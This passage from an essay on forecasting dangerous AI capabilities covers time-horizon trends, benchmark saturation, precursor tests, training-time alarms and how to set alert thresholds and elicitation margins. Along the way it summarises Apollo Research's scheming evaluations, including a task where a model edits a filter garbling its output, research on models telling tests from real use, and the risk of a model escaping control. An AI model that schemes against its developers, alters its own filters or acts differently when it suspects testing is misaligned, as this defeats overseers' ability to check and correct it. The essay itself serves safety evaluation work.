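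This method also can't place a test that every model fails. If the best model has a capability of 2 and scores zero, the test's difficulty could be 8 or 20, and forecasts based on those two values would be many years apart. Time horizons have an advantage here because people can time a task before any model has completed it. They are a poorer guide to how difficult a task is for models, but they give some indication of where a dangerous task lies on the scale while every model still scores zero.

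### How well the trends have forecast later models

Researchers had several ways to make such forecasts. For example, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), cited by Kwa and colleagues, used training compute and other measures to forecast benchmark scores. The time-horizon trend has now had a fairly demanding test.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 59 minutes. Extending the long-run 212-day trend from there gives about 6 hours in September 2026, while extending the 104-day trend gives about 43 hours. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that METR found it could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the 212-day estimate was too low by a factor of more than six, and the 104-day estimate was about 3 hours too high.

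METR measured GPT-6 Astra on a different set of tasks, so the close match is partly luck. Forecasters in early 2025 had good reasons to prefer the longer trend, because it covered six years and Kwa's group had warned that extrapolating from the 2024 models alone would not be robust. Kwa and colleagues used the longer trend and expected models to handle month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. If horizons instead doubled every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would grow to 167 hours, about a month of work, in the spring of 2027.

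Even a forecast that allowed for the acceleration soon looked too low. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster pace was real, with an 80th percentile of 40. By early March she considered this much too conservative, because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

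In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a twofold acceleration in their index within two to three months. But in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues, working with real data, still found the faster trend of 2024 difficult to distinguish from noise.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which trends predict best. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data, checked them against models released in the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They did this for four measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools.

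On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and older models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data did not show whether progress would continue at its new pace or keep getting faster.

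Horizons rose smoothly enough for a straight line on a logarithmic scale to forecast them for a year or more, which is somewhat reassuring. But both large errors were in the same direction, and a warning system needs to allow for another change in the growth rate.

### When the longest tasks are too easy

To find where a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need tasks that it often fails. By early 2026 METR was running out of them. Suppose a suite has ten tasks of about 16 hours, and *β* is 1. A model that completes six of them has a horizon of 24 hours. If it completes eight, the horizon is 64 hours, and if it completes nine, it is 144. If it completes all ten, the tasks set no upper limit on its horizon. Two or three results, any of which could depend on a badly written task, therefore determine whether the model is within a developer's safety buffer or far beyond it.

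Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12 times the lower end, or 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is more than a year of progress. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

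Saturation is a bigger problem for safety decisions than for studying trends. To release a model, a developer needs evidence that it can't do something dangerous, and a saturated suite doesn't provide that because it shows only what the model can do. The 80% horizon stays useful somewhat longer because it depends on shorter tasks, and there are more of those. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours and *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is 10 hours.

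The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but people have to do them to establish how long they take. Having three people each attempt ten month-long tasks would take about 5,000 hours, twice as much human work as Kwa and colleagues collected for their whole study. Estimating the times instead of measuring them would take less work but make the scale less trustworthy.

METR published its next major update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also explains how METR calculates its capability index, MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Time horizons continued to grow exponentially.

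By contrast, models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results matter most for warnings about AI systems automating AI research, where choosing what to work on is a large part of the job. They are much less reassuring about cyberattacks, where success is easier to check.

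### Lewis's objection to every scale

All these forecasts treat equal steps on a scale as equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability justifies this, though he accepts that the measures put models in roughly the right order. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better. People routinely draw that kind of conclusion about AI models.

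Treating time horizons as a direct measure of capability can give absurd results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the 426-minute gain would count as a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Taking the logarithm avoids this. Lewis finds that the share of METR's tasks a model completes rises almost linearly with the logarithm of its horizon, by about six percentage points per doubling. He suggests that the exponential growth in horizons may come mostly from people needing exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them.

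The step sizes on the Epoch index depend on its S-curve, which counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well. With that line, the second rise would be 1.65 times the first, rather than twice.

Lewis considers that a minor problem compared with the choice of benchmarks, because people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and on average they distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. METR's suite may have a similar fault, since it combines tasks shorter than a minute with a separate set of longer ones, and scores began to rise faster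 at about the point where models moved from the first set to the second. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, but if he is right, the two scales don't independently confirm that progress sped up in 2024.

### What a warning system would lose

If Lewis is right, developers can still rank models, define a threshold as a particular score, and forecast when models will reach it. Suppose three models released four months apart have horizons of 10, 20 and 40 hours, and the threshold is 160 hours. A straight line on a logarithmic scale reaches the threshold 8 months after the last release, while a straight line through the last two points on an ordinary scale reaches it after 24 months. Forecasters can choose between these dates without knowing whether either scale measures "true" capability. They only need to know which kind of line has better predicted later models, and so far that is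 the logarithmic one.

Equal distances on a task-difficulty scale may not represent equal increases in danger. A safety buffer of two doublings in time horizon may cover a large increase in danger at one point on the scale and hardly any at another. A developer that found its buffer sufficient for models with a one-hour horizon couldn't assume that the same buffer would be enough at 40 hours. It would have to use tests closer to the harm to check what a model at the alert threshold can do.

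Thresholds defined by the speed of progress have a more serious problem, because "twice as fast" has no definite meaning unless a step in capability today is the same size as a step two years ago. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that one of Anthropic's thresholds depends on whether overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR investigated this question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's estimate as about twice the rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.

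That interval covers uncertainty in the estimate, but it may not cover the choice of scale. If newer benchmarks separate models 1.5 times as sharply and the index doesn't fully correct for this, part of the measured doubling could be an artefact. The evidence doesn't show that this happened. A developer can reduce the risk by calculating the rate on both a fixed set of tests and the full index, and by choosing the method before seeing the results.

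### Can a general score stand in for a specific danger?

Lewis advises asking narrower questions and using concrete evidence for each. For cyber risk, he suggests incidents, insurance premiums, newly reported software flaws and cyber evaluations. Even so, a general index appeals to developers because it takes little work to produce, uses existing results and is hard to saturate.

A general capability index can rank models differently from a more specific test. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. An alert set at 165 on the general index would have flagged Astra but missed Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 was better at software. Three points are only about two months of progress at the recent rate,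 so using the wrong index here would delay a warning by about that long.

The error can be far larger when the danger depends on skills that benchmarks cover poorly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from the index with those that OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside their companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a developer worried about automated research could raise the alarm more than a year and a half too soon.

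Evaluators can measure the horizon for cyberattacks directly, as AISI does. AISI first estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months, and the best models then exceeded both trends. METR's mixed suite was already showing a doubling time of about four months, so the general trend would have predicted the pace of cyber progress better than AISI's first estimate did.

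This is weaker support for general scores than it seems, because METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks and both sets of models had similar training. METR also found exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference in horizon is 3.3 doublings, or a little over a year of progress if each doubling takes four months. A general trend can therefore help check how fast a dangerous ability is growing, but only tests of that ability can show its current level.

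Neither kind of score will identify every dangerous model. METR's 2024 protocol gives the example of a model that is extraordinarily persuasive but not very good at using a computer. It would have a short time horizon but could still do a great deal of harm. A developer might also train a model specifically to find software flaws, which would raise its cyber ability with little effect on a general index. In both cases, the usual relationship between the general score and the danger would not hold, and a developer would discover this only by testing for the danger directly.

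## Signals that come before the ability itself

A difficulty scale, a step count or a log-likelihood gives warning only if some score rises gradually before the ability appears. A better metric smooths out many reported jumps, but some remain. To anticipate those, an evaluator has to find something else that changes earlier, such as a simpler skill, the model's response to extra training, or a structure forming inside the network.

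### Abilities that switch on

Induction heads are the best-studied case. An attention head is a component of a language model that selects which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head uses the token that followed the first "A" to make "B" more likely. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), these heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, when a large model is 1% or 2% of the way through. In the same window, models suddenly get much better at using information from earlier in a text, but the overall loss shows only a small bump. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that similar breakthroughs happen throughout training and that the total loss hides them by averaging over everything.

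In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when small models learn to continue a repeated string. They used five sizes of the open Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten versions that differed only in their random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the network's starting values. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, and the rest learned it at widely varying times. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it. In the run they plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next.

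That graph alone doesn't prove the change was abrupt under every metric, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would look flat on it. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it, and recovered most of the ability. The earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns, but the rest of the network was nearly ready.

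*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that some jumps remain when the metric changes. The researchers trained 200 small networks of each size, differing only in random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could add these longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

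For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, because training large models hundreds of times would cost too much. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. The log-likelihoods at the 10% mixture also formed two groups, while the copies' general training loss formed only one.

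This second result is less worrying than it sounds. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the models near zero scored that low mostly because they didn't answer in the required format. The addition experiment is better evidence, and so is a third experiment, on grammar. Most of the six-layer networks in it learned the correct rule for forming English questions and scored 100%, while a few learned a simpler, wrong rule and scored 0%. All of these results come from small models doing simple tasks.

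Even so, the splitting matters when reading a trend, because the *chance* that a run would succeed changed gradually with size. Suppose that chance is 5%, 20%, 50% and 80% for four successive sizes. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 38% chance that the first three will fail, and if the fourth then succeeds, the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly. A developer that trains ten models of each size has a 40% chance of at least one success at the smallest size and an 89% chance at the next. Repeating small training runs can therefore provide an early signal. For the same reason, one model's failure doesn't show that a competitor's model of the same size, or a retrained copy, would fail too.

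An abrupt change can still be predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens *N* at which induction heads start to form follows

$$N = T\,b^{0.63}\,c^{0.38}$$

where *b* is the number of text passages the model processes per update, *c* is the length of each passage in tokens, and *T* is a constant. Doubling *b* delays the change by about 55%. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. So a developer could date this jump before training begins. But the formula comes from watching the same jump many times in models where researchers knew exactly what to look for, and nobody has a collection like that for a dangerous ability.

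### Precursor tests

The usual substitute is a precursor test, which checks for a simpler skill that the dangerous task requires. Models should acquire the simpler skill first, so the test gives evaluators a warning. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes such skills as links in a causal chain that runs from basic abilities towards catastrophic ones. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before robust autonomy.

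Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is one of the few organisations to have checked whether its own precursors worked. In May 2024 it built tests of two skills it thought a model would need for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. The first was the model's ability to reason about itself. In one task, it has to send an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter is garbling its output, and remove the word from the filter's list. The second was keeping track of what somebody else knows, for example by ordering party supplies without revealing a baby's sex to the user. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which a model discovers that its assigned goal conflicts with what its developers want.

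Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares 22 models' scores on precursor tests with their scores on scheming tests, running every test 100 times per model. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, which gave different numbers of hints. Apollo looked for a pair of cut-offs that would have given reliable warning, meaning that no model below the precursor cut-off scored above the scheming cut-off. It tried 100 pairs at each difficulty level. Some pairs missed few models, but often for almost trivial reasons, such as a scheming cut-off set as high as 0.85. Many pairs that would have been useful failed to flag models that exceeded the scheming cut-off. Precursor scores also explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy versions predicted somewhat better than the others, and Apollo calls the hard versions "neutral or actively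 misleading."

The hard versions failed because many of them depended on a single odd insight, such as suspecting that something is altering your output. Even very capable models often scored zero. Scheming may well require some ability to reason about oneself, but it doesn't require passing such a test without a hint. So even when a precursor skill is necessary, a test of it can be harder than the dangerous ability it is supposed to precede.

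The scheming tests were also a poor target for prediction. Apollo acknowledges that they mix ability with inclination, so a model able to scheme might score low because it isn't inclined to. That could explain why the precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with a general intelligence score, while the scheming scores had a correlation of only 0.412, which was not statistically significant. The high precursor correlation also suggests that the precursor tests mostly measured general ability, in which case an ordinary benchmark would have given much the same warning for less work. I wouldn't be surprised if precursors did better for hacking, where inclination matters less, but this study can't show that.

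Apollo advises measuring the dangerous ability directly wherever possible, and trying to build such a test before settling for a precursor. But a direct test may read zero until the ability is present. Giving the model hints partly solves this problem. If a direct test offers several levels of help, weak models can score above zero at the easy level, and Apollo's predictions worked best on easy versions.

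### Fine-tuning as a look ahead

An evaluator can also give a weak model extra training on the task and see whether the ability appears. Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They found that fine-tuned models still show a flat stretch followed by a rise, but the rise starts in weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples move it further. They describe the pattern with two formulas:

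$$\text{Score} = A\,\max\big(E(D) - L,\; 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

*L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing, and *E(D)* is the loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on *D* examples. The other letters are fitted constants. To forecast when a model will show the ability without fine-tuning, they set *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

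Suppose *k* is 0.08, *α* is 1 and *C* is 1.7. The ability then appears at a loss of 2.36 with fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, at 2.18 with fine-tuning on 400, and at 1.83 with five examples in a prompt. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.1 would see only chance performance when prompting it, but could fit the curve to results from fine-tuned models and predict that the ability will appear with prompting once the loss falls by another 0.27.

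The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA models, fitting the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checking it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter ones. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the stronger checkpoints to find out how early a forecast could succeed:

| Task | How far ahead, in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
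| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This would be enough warning for two of the four tasks if a developer's next model uses three times the computation of its last, but for none if it uses ten times as much. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding scores across a thousandfold increase in computation, but only for problems its small models could already sometimes solve.

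The tolerance of 0.1 is also less strict than it looks. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which even the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored only 0.16%. They forecast that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Since a difference of 0.15 in loss corresponds to a model more than four times as large, an error of 0.1 could mean misjudging the required model size by a factor of nearly three. Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody could check the forecast.

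For a dangerous ability, the fine-tuning method needs training examples of the dangerous task, which somebody has to write and guard. It may also work less well when a task combines many skills, as a long cyberattack does. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out something already there. A positive result is still useful even if the forecast is wrong, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can fine-tune it too. A model that becomes dangerous after 400 examples is therefore already a risk if its developer plans to publish the weights or if someone might steal them.

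### A change inside the network

The third kind of signal comes from watching the network's components during training. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), small networks learning simple algorithms improved suddenly after a long plateau, but their attention had been shifting gradually towards the right pattern before the loss dropped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* collects similar cases in language models, including attention to sentence structure that forms before scores on a grammar test improve. It also warns that nearly all this evidence is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, work out what to measure, and then go back through saved checkpoints to watch the mechanism form. Such studies show that a warning existed, but not that anyone would have recognised it at the time.

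*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, by Gunner Levi Howe, makes its forecasts before the ability appears. Induction heads depend on an earlier component, a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds, and raised an alarm when a measure of previous-token attention passed a fixed level. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the time the ability took to appear. The networks gained the ability in nearly the same order as their alarms (a rank correlation of 0.977). An alarm based on training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

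Howe used half the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the time the ability appeared in all 15 remaining runs. The forecasting rule, fixed in advance, also succeeded in 10 of 10 runs of a wider network and 9 of 10 runs in a different artificial language. But it failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had a similar effect.

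What stayed roughly constant was the ratio. Across 80 runs, the alarm, or anchor, came at a median of 84% of the way to the ability, which gives

$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{anchor}}$$

If the alarm went off at step 5,000, the rule would predict that the ability appears at about step 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe found this rule after seeing the data, so he fixed the interval and tested it on five new runs at a learning rate he had not tried. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all five. That is encouraging, but a rule that was right only 55% of the time would pass such a test one time in twenty.

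The false-alarm tests are the most useful part for evaluators. Howe blocked some networks from ever gaining the ability, either by removing repetition from their training text or by giving them only one layer. In the first language, the alarm never went off in these blocked runs. He then designed a second language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the alarm went off in 10 out of 10 blocked runs. Requiring an early change in behaviour at the same time removed all ten false alarms, and this combined alarm gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice in the networks that did gain the ability. When each language was tested with the alarm suited to it, there were no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, though by the usual bound for zero events, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 9%.

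Howe lists "Frontier applicability" as not established, and gives good reasons. Researchers know what comes before an induction head, but not what comes before most of the abilities that worry people. A frontier developer trains each model once and has no blocked copies to test for false alarms. Changes in training methods can change the timing, and nobody knows why the ratio is about 0.84 or whether it holds for other abilities. Even if it did, the alarm for an ability that appears on day 100 of training would not sound until day 84. Sixteen days is long enough to pause and run more tests, but probably not to build new security.

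### Barnett and Thiergart's objection

Barnett and Thiergart think better precursors wouldn't solve the problem, at least while evaluators judge abilities by observed behaviour. More frequent testing wouldn't help if a precursor and the dangerous ability arrived together. This could happen if both depend on a third factor, or if a new algorithm or better prompting improves both at once.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a companion paper, lists assumptions that a developer would have to justify, including that the precursor is necessary, that the test measures it well, that evaluators have brought out the model's full ability, and that the gap in computation is large enough to catch the precursor in time. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are likely, such as a model managing basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door.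 But they argue that no one can yet rigorously establish such an ordering, and that there may be too few generations of models before dangerous ones arrive to build up a track record. They want regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions.

The experiments support much of this. Apollo's models passed scheming tests without passing the precursor tests, and Zhao's networks gained or missed a skill by chance. Howe's results are a partial exception, because one-layer networks never learned the ability, which is direct evidence that the missing structure was necessary. So researchers can test whether a precursor is necessary when they understand the mechanism. But they are far from knowing which component skill a model must have before it can plan an attack, especially if it can find a route that no human would take.

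An imperfect warning sign can still be useful, provided nobody treats its absence as proof of safety. How serious a missed warning would be depends on the type of risk. If the risk is that people misuse the model, a developer can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. If the risk is that the model itself escapes control, Barnett and Thiergart point out that it may already be too late by the time the model is being trained or used internally.

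### What validation a precursor needs

Before developers make a safeguard depend on a precursor, they should be able to explain why the dangerous ability requires that precursor, and they should have tried to disprove that explanation. The most direct way is to block the precursor in small models and see whether the ability still appears. If it does, models can gain the ability without the precursor, and a test for the precursor can miss it.

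The developer then needs a record of the order in which the signal and the ability appeared, across different model families and seeds, with equal effort put into eliciting both. Even with no misses, it takes 29 independent cases to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. Apollo's 22 models would not have been enough even if every one had fitted the pattern, and models from the same company are hardly independent. Since no dangerous ability has appeared 29 separate times, most of these cases would have to come from harmless abilities that resemble it, and adding more of them would not show whether the same order holds for the dangerous ability.

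The record must also include models that never gain the ability, because false alarms can occur only in those models. Some of them should be trained in a way that encourages the precursor anyway, as with Howe's second language. The precursor should also predict the ability better than a general capability score does, or there is little point in continuing to measure it.

This evidence is weak if the developer chose the warning rule after seeing the results. Howe, in separate experiments on networks that generalise long after memorising their training data, found a signal that seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning. It failed on fresh runs, which showed that it had been detecting his own changes to the training rather than the approaching ability. A developer should therefore write down the alarm level, the expected delay and what would count as a miss, then apply them unchanged to new models.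 The shortest delay in those trials matters more than the median, because it must cover both the interval between tests and the time needed to put the safeguard in place.

A major change in training method means repeating at least part of this work. In the same experiments, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms under normal training stopped giving advance warning when the training changed, while a simpler signal that was more prone to false alarms kept working. A precursor that hasn't passed these checks can still be a reason to test a model more closely, but it shouldn't be a reason to skip the direct test.

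## Setting the alert threshold

A developer that trusts its metric still has to choose the score that counts as a warning. The alert threshold needs to be low enough that safeguards aren't late, but not so low that the alert comes long before anyone needs it. On a scale where progress is roughly linear, such as the logarithm of the time horizon, a developer can find the threshold by subtraction.

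### The calculation

Measured in doublings of the time horizon, the alert threshold *A* is

$$A = T - \frac{m+s}{d} - e - z\sigma$$

*T* is the capability threshold. The developer runs tests every *m* months and needs *s* months to prepare safeguards. If horizons double every *d* months, they could double (*m* + *s*)/*d* times before the safeguards are ready. The testing interval counts in full because a new model could pass the alert threshold the day after a test.

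The elicitation margin *e* allows for other people eliciting more capability from the model than the evaluators did. The last term allows for measurement error, where *σ* is the standard error of the score and *z* is the number of standard errors the developer wants to guard against. If *z* is 1.645, the score will be too low by more than this margin only 5% of the time. The safety buffer is the sum of all the terms after *T*.

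All inputs in the following example are assumed. The developer considers a 64-hour horizon dangerous, tests every 3 months and needs 5 months to prepare safeguards. It allows one doubling for elicitation, and its scores have a standard error of half a doubling.

| Part of the buffer | Doublings, if horizons double every 4 months | Doublings, if they double every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests (3 months) | 0.75 | 1.50 |
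| Growth while preparing safeguards (5 months) | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Elicitation margin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Measurement error (1.645 × 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Total | 3.82 | 5.82 |
| Alert threshold | 4.5 hours | 1.1 hours |

An alert at 4.5 hours leaves room for errors and delays before models reach the danger level of 64 hours. In the worst case, a model scores just under 4.5 hours when its true horizon is 8 hours, and an attacker with better tools gets 16 hours from it. Three months later, when the developer's next test triggers the alert, the same attacker could get 27 hours from the newest model. By the time the safeguards are ready, that attacker could get 64 hours.

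At the faster pace, the alert threshold falls to about an hour. Testing monthly instead of every three months would raise it to 2.3 hours, and so would cutting the work on safeguards from five months to three. METR says a round of testing typically takes at least one to two weeks, from setting up the model to checking its runs for cheating. Adding two weeks to the slower example lowers the threshold from 4.5 hours to 4.2.

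Another advantage of a low alert threshold is that evaluators can tell when a model reaches it. In May 2026, METR's task suite couldn't give reliable time horizons above 16 hours, so nobody could have used it to confirm that a model had reached 64 hours. A score of 4.5 hours was well within its range.

### What better elicitation adds

How large should the elicitation margin be? Recent measurements range from almost nothing to more than the one doubling in the example.

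The evidence is strongest for gains from longer computing time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points when the limit went from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scores rose by 11.7 points when the limit went from 1 million tokens to 10 million, though the test used only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark with an already generous limit, nearly doubling the tokens added 0.3 points.

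Cyber tasks belong with the first group. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, although "still improving" is a fairly low bar that means gaining at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Newer models also tended to make better use of large limits, so an elicitation margin that a developer measured on last year's model may be too small for this year's.

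McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer, which raised scores by 6 to 17 points. They counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model could not identify which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points without feedback and 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct. The right margin therefore depends on whether the attacker can tell which attempts worked, which is easier in hacking than in laboratory work.

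These gains are in percentage points, but the formula uses doublings. If every task in a test is equally long and success falls with length as in METR's simplest curve, a rise from 50% to 62% equals 0.7 doublings. Across METR's whole suite, where task lengths vary widely, a model gains only about six points per doubling, so a 12-point rise would equal about two doublings. Both conversions are rough, but they suggest that a margin of one doubling is reasonable but not cautious.

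Better tools sometimes don't improve a model's measured performance. METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, or about half, and Codex won in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed its horizon.

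A bad scaffold can still make the measured horizon much too short. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it measured a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes with its usual scaffold and less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's own product. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, but the difference is at least 1.4 doublings. An evaluator who had used only Codex would have needed a larger margin than the one in the example.

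*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge if a conversation came from a test or from real use. Earlier researchers had used a fixed set of prompts chosen for GPT-4.1. Choosing the prompts separately for each model raised scores by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though it made hardly any difference for one of the four models compared.

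*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, cites METR's 2024 finding that elicitation changed results on some agent tasks much more than the choice of model version did. The small gaps METR found later may mean that standard scaffolds have caught up, at least for software tasks. It would be risky to assume the same for a field where evaluators have had less practice.

METR's 2024 protocol counts elicitation as good enough if another team could not quickly and predictably improve the score. It also advises a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to have a person do the task. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the margin also has to cover fine-tuning by outsiders, who will have years to improve on the evaluators' work.

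### How wrong a score can be

The standard error of half a doubling is based on real measurements. METR (2026) says the 95% confidence intervals on its horizons often extend a factor of two, or one doubling, in both directions. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so one standard error is about half a doubling. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which gives a standard error of 0.57 doublings. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon was near the top of the suite's range, the standard error was 0.93 doublings, so errors grow as models approach the longest tasks.

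Under METR's 2024 protocol, when the interval around a score includes a threshold, the evaluator should either rerun the tasks until the interval falls below the threshold, correcting for the choice of when to stop, or treat the model as having crossed it. METR believes that most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, so reducing it requires new tasks rather than more runs of the same ones. Halving the standard error in the example would shrink the buffer by 0.41 doublings. At a doubling every four months, that is equivalent to preparing the safeguards seven weeks faster.

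Confidence intervals leave out some errors, and several of these make recent models look better than they are. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Dropping tasks published online cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few research tasks on which it did unusually well. Errors in the human working times might inflate the best models' horizons by about a further 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction.

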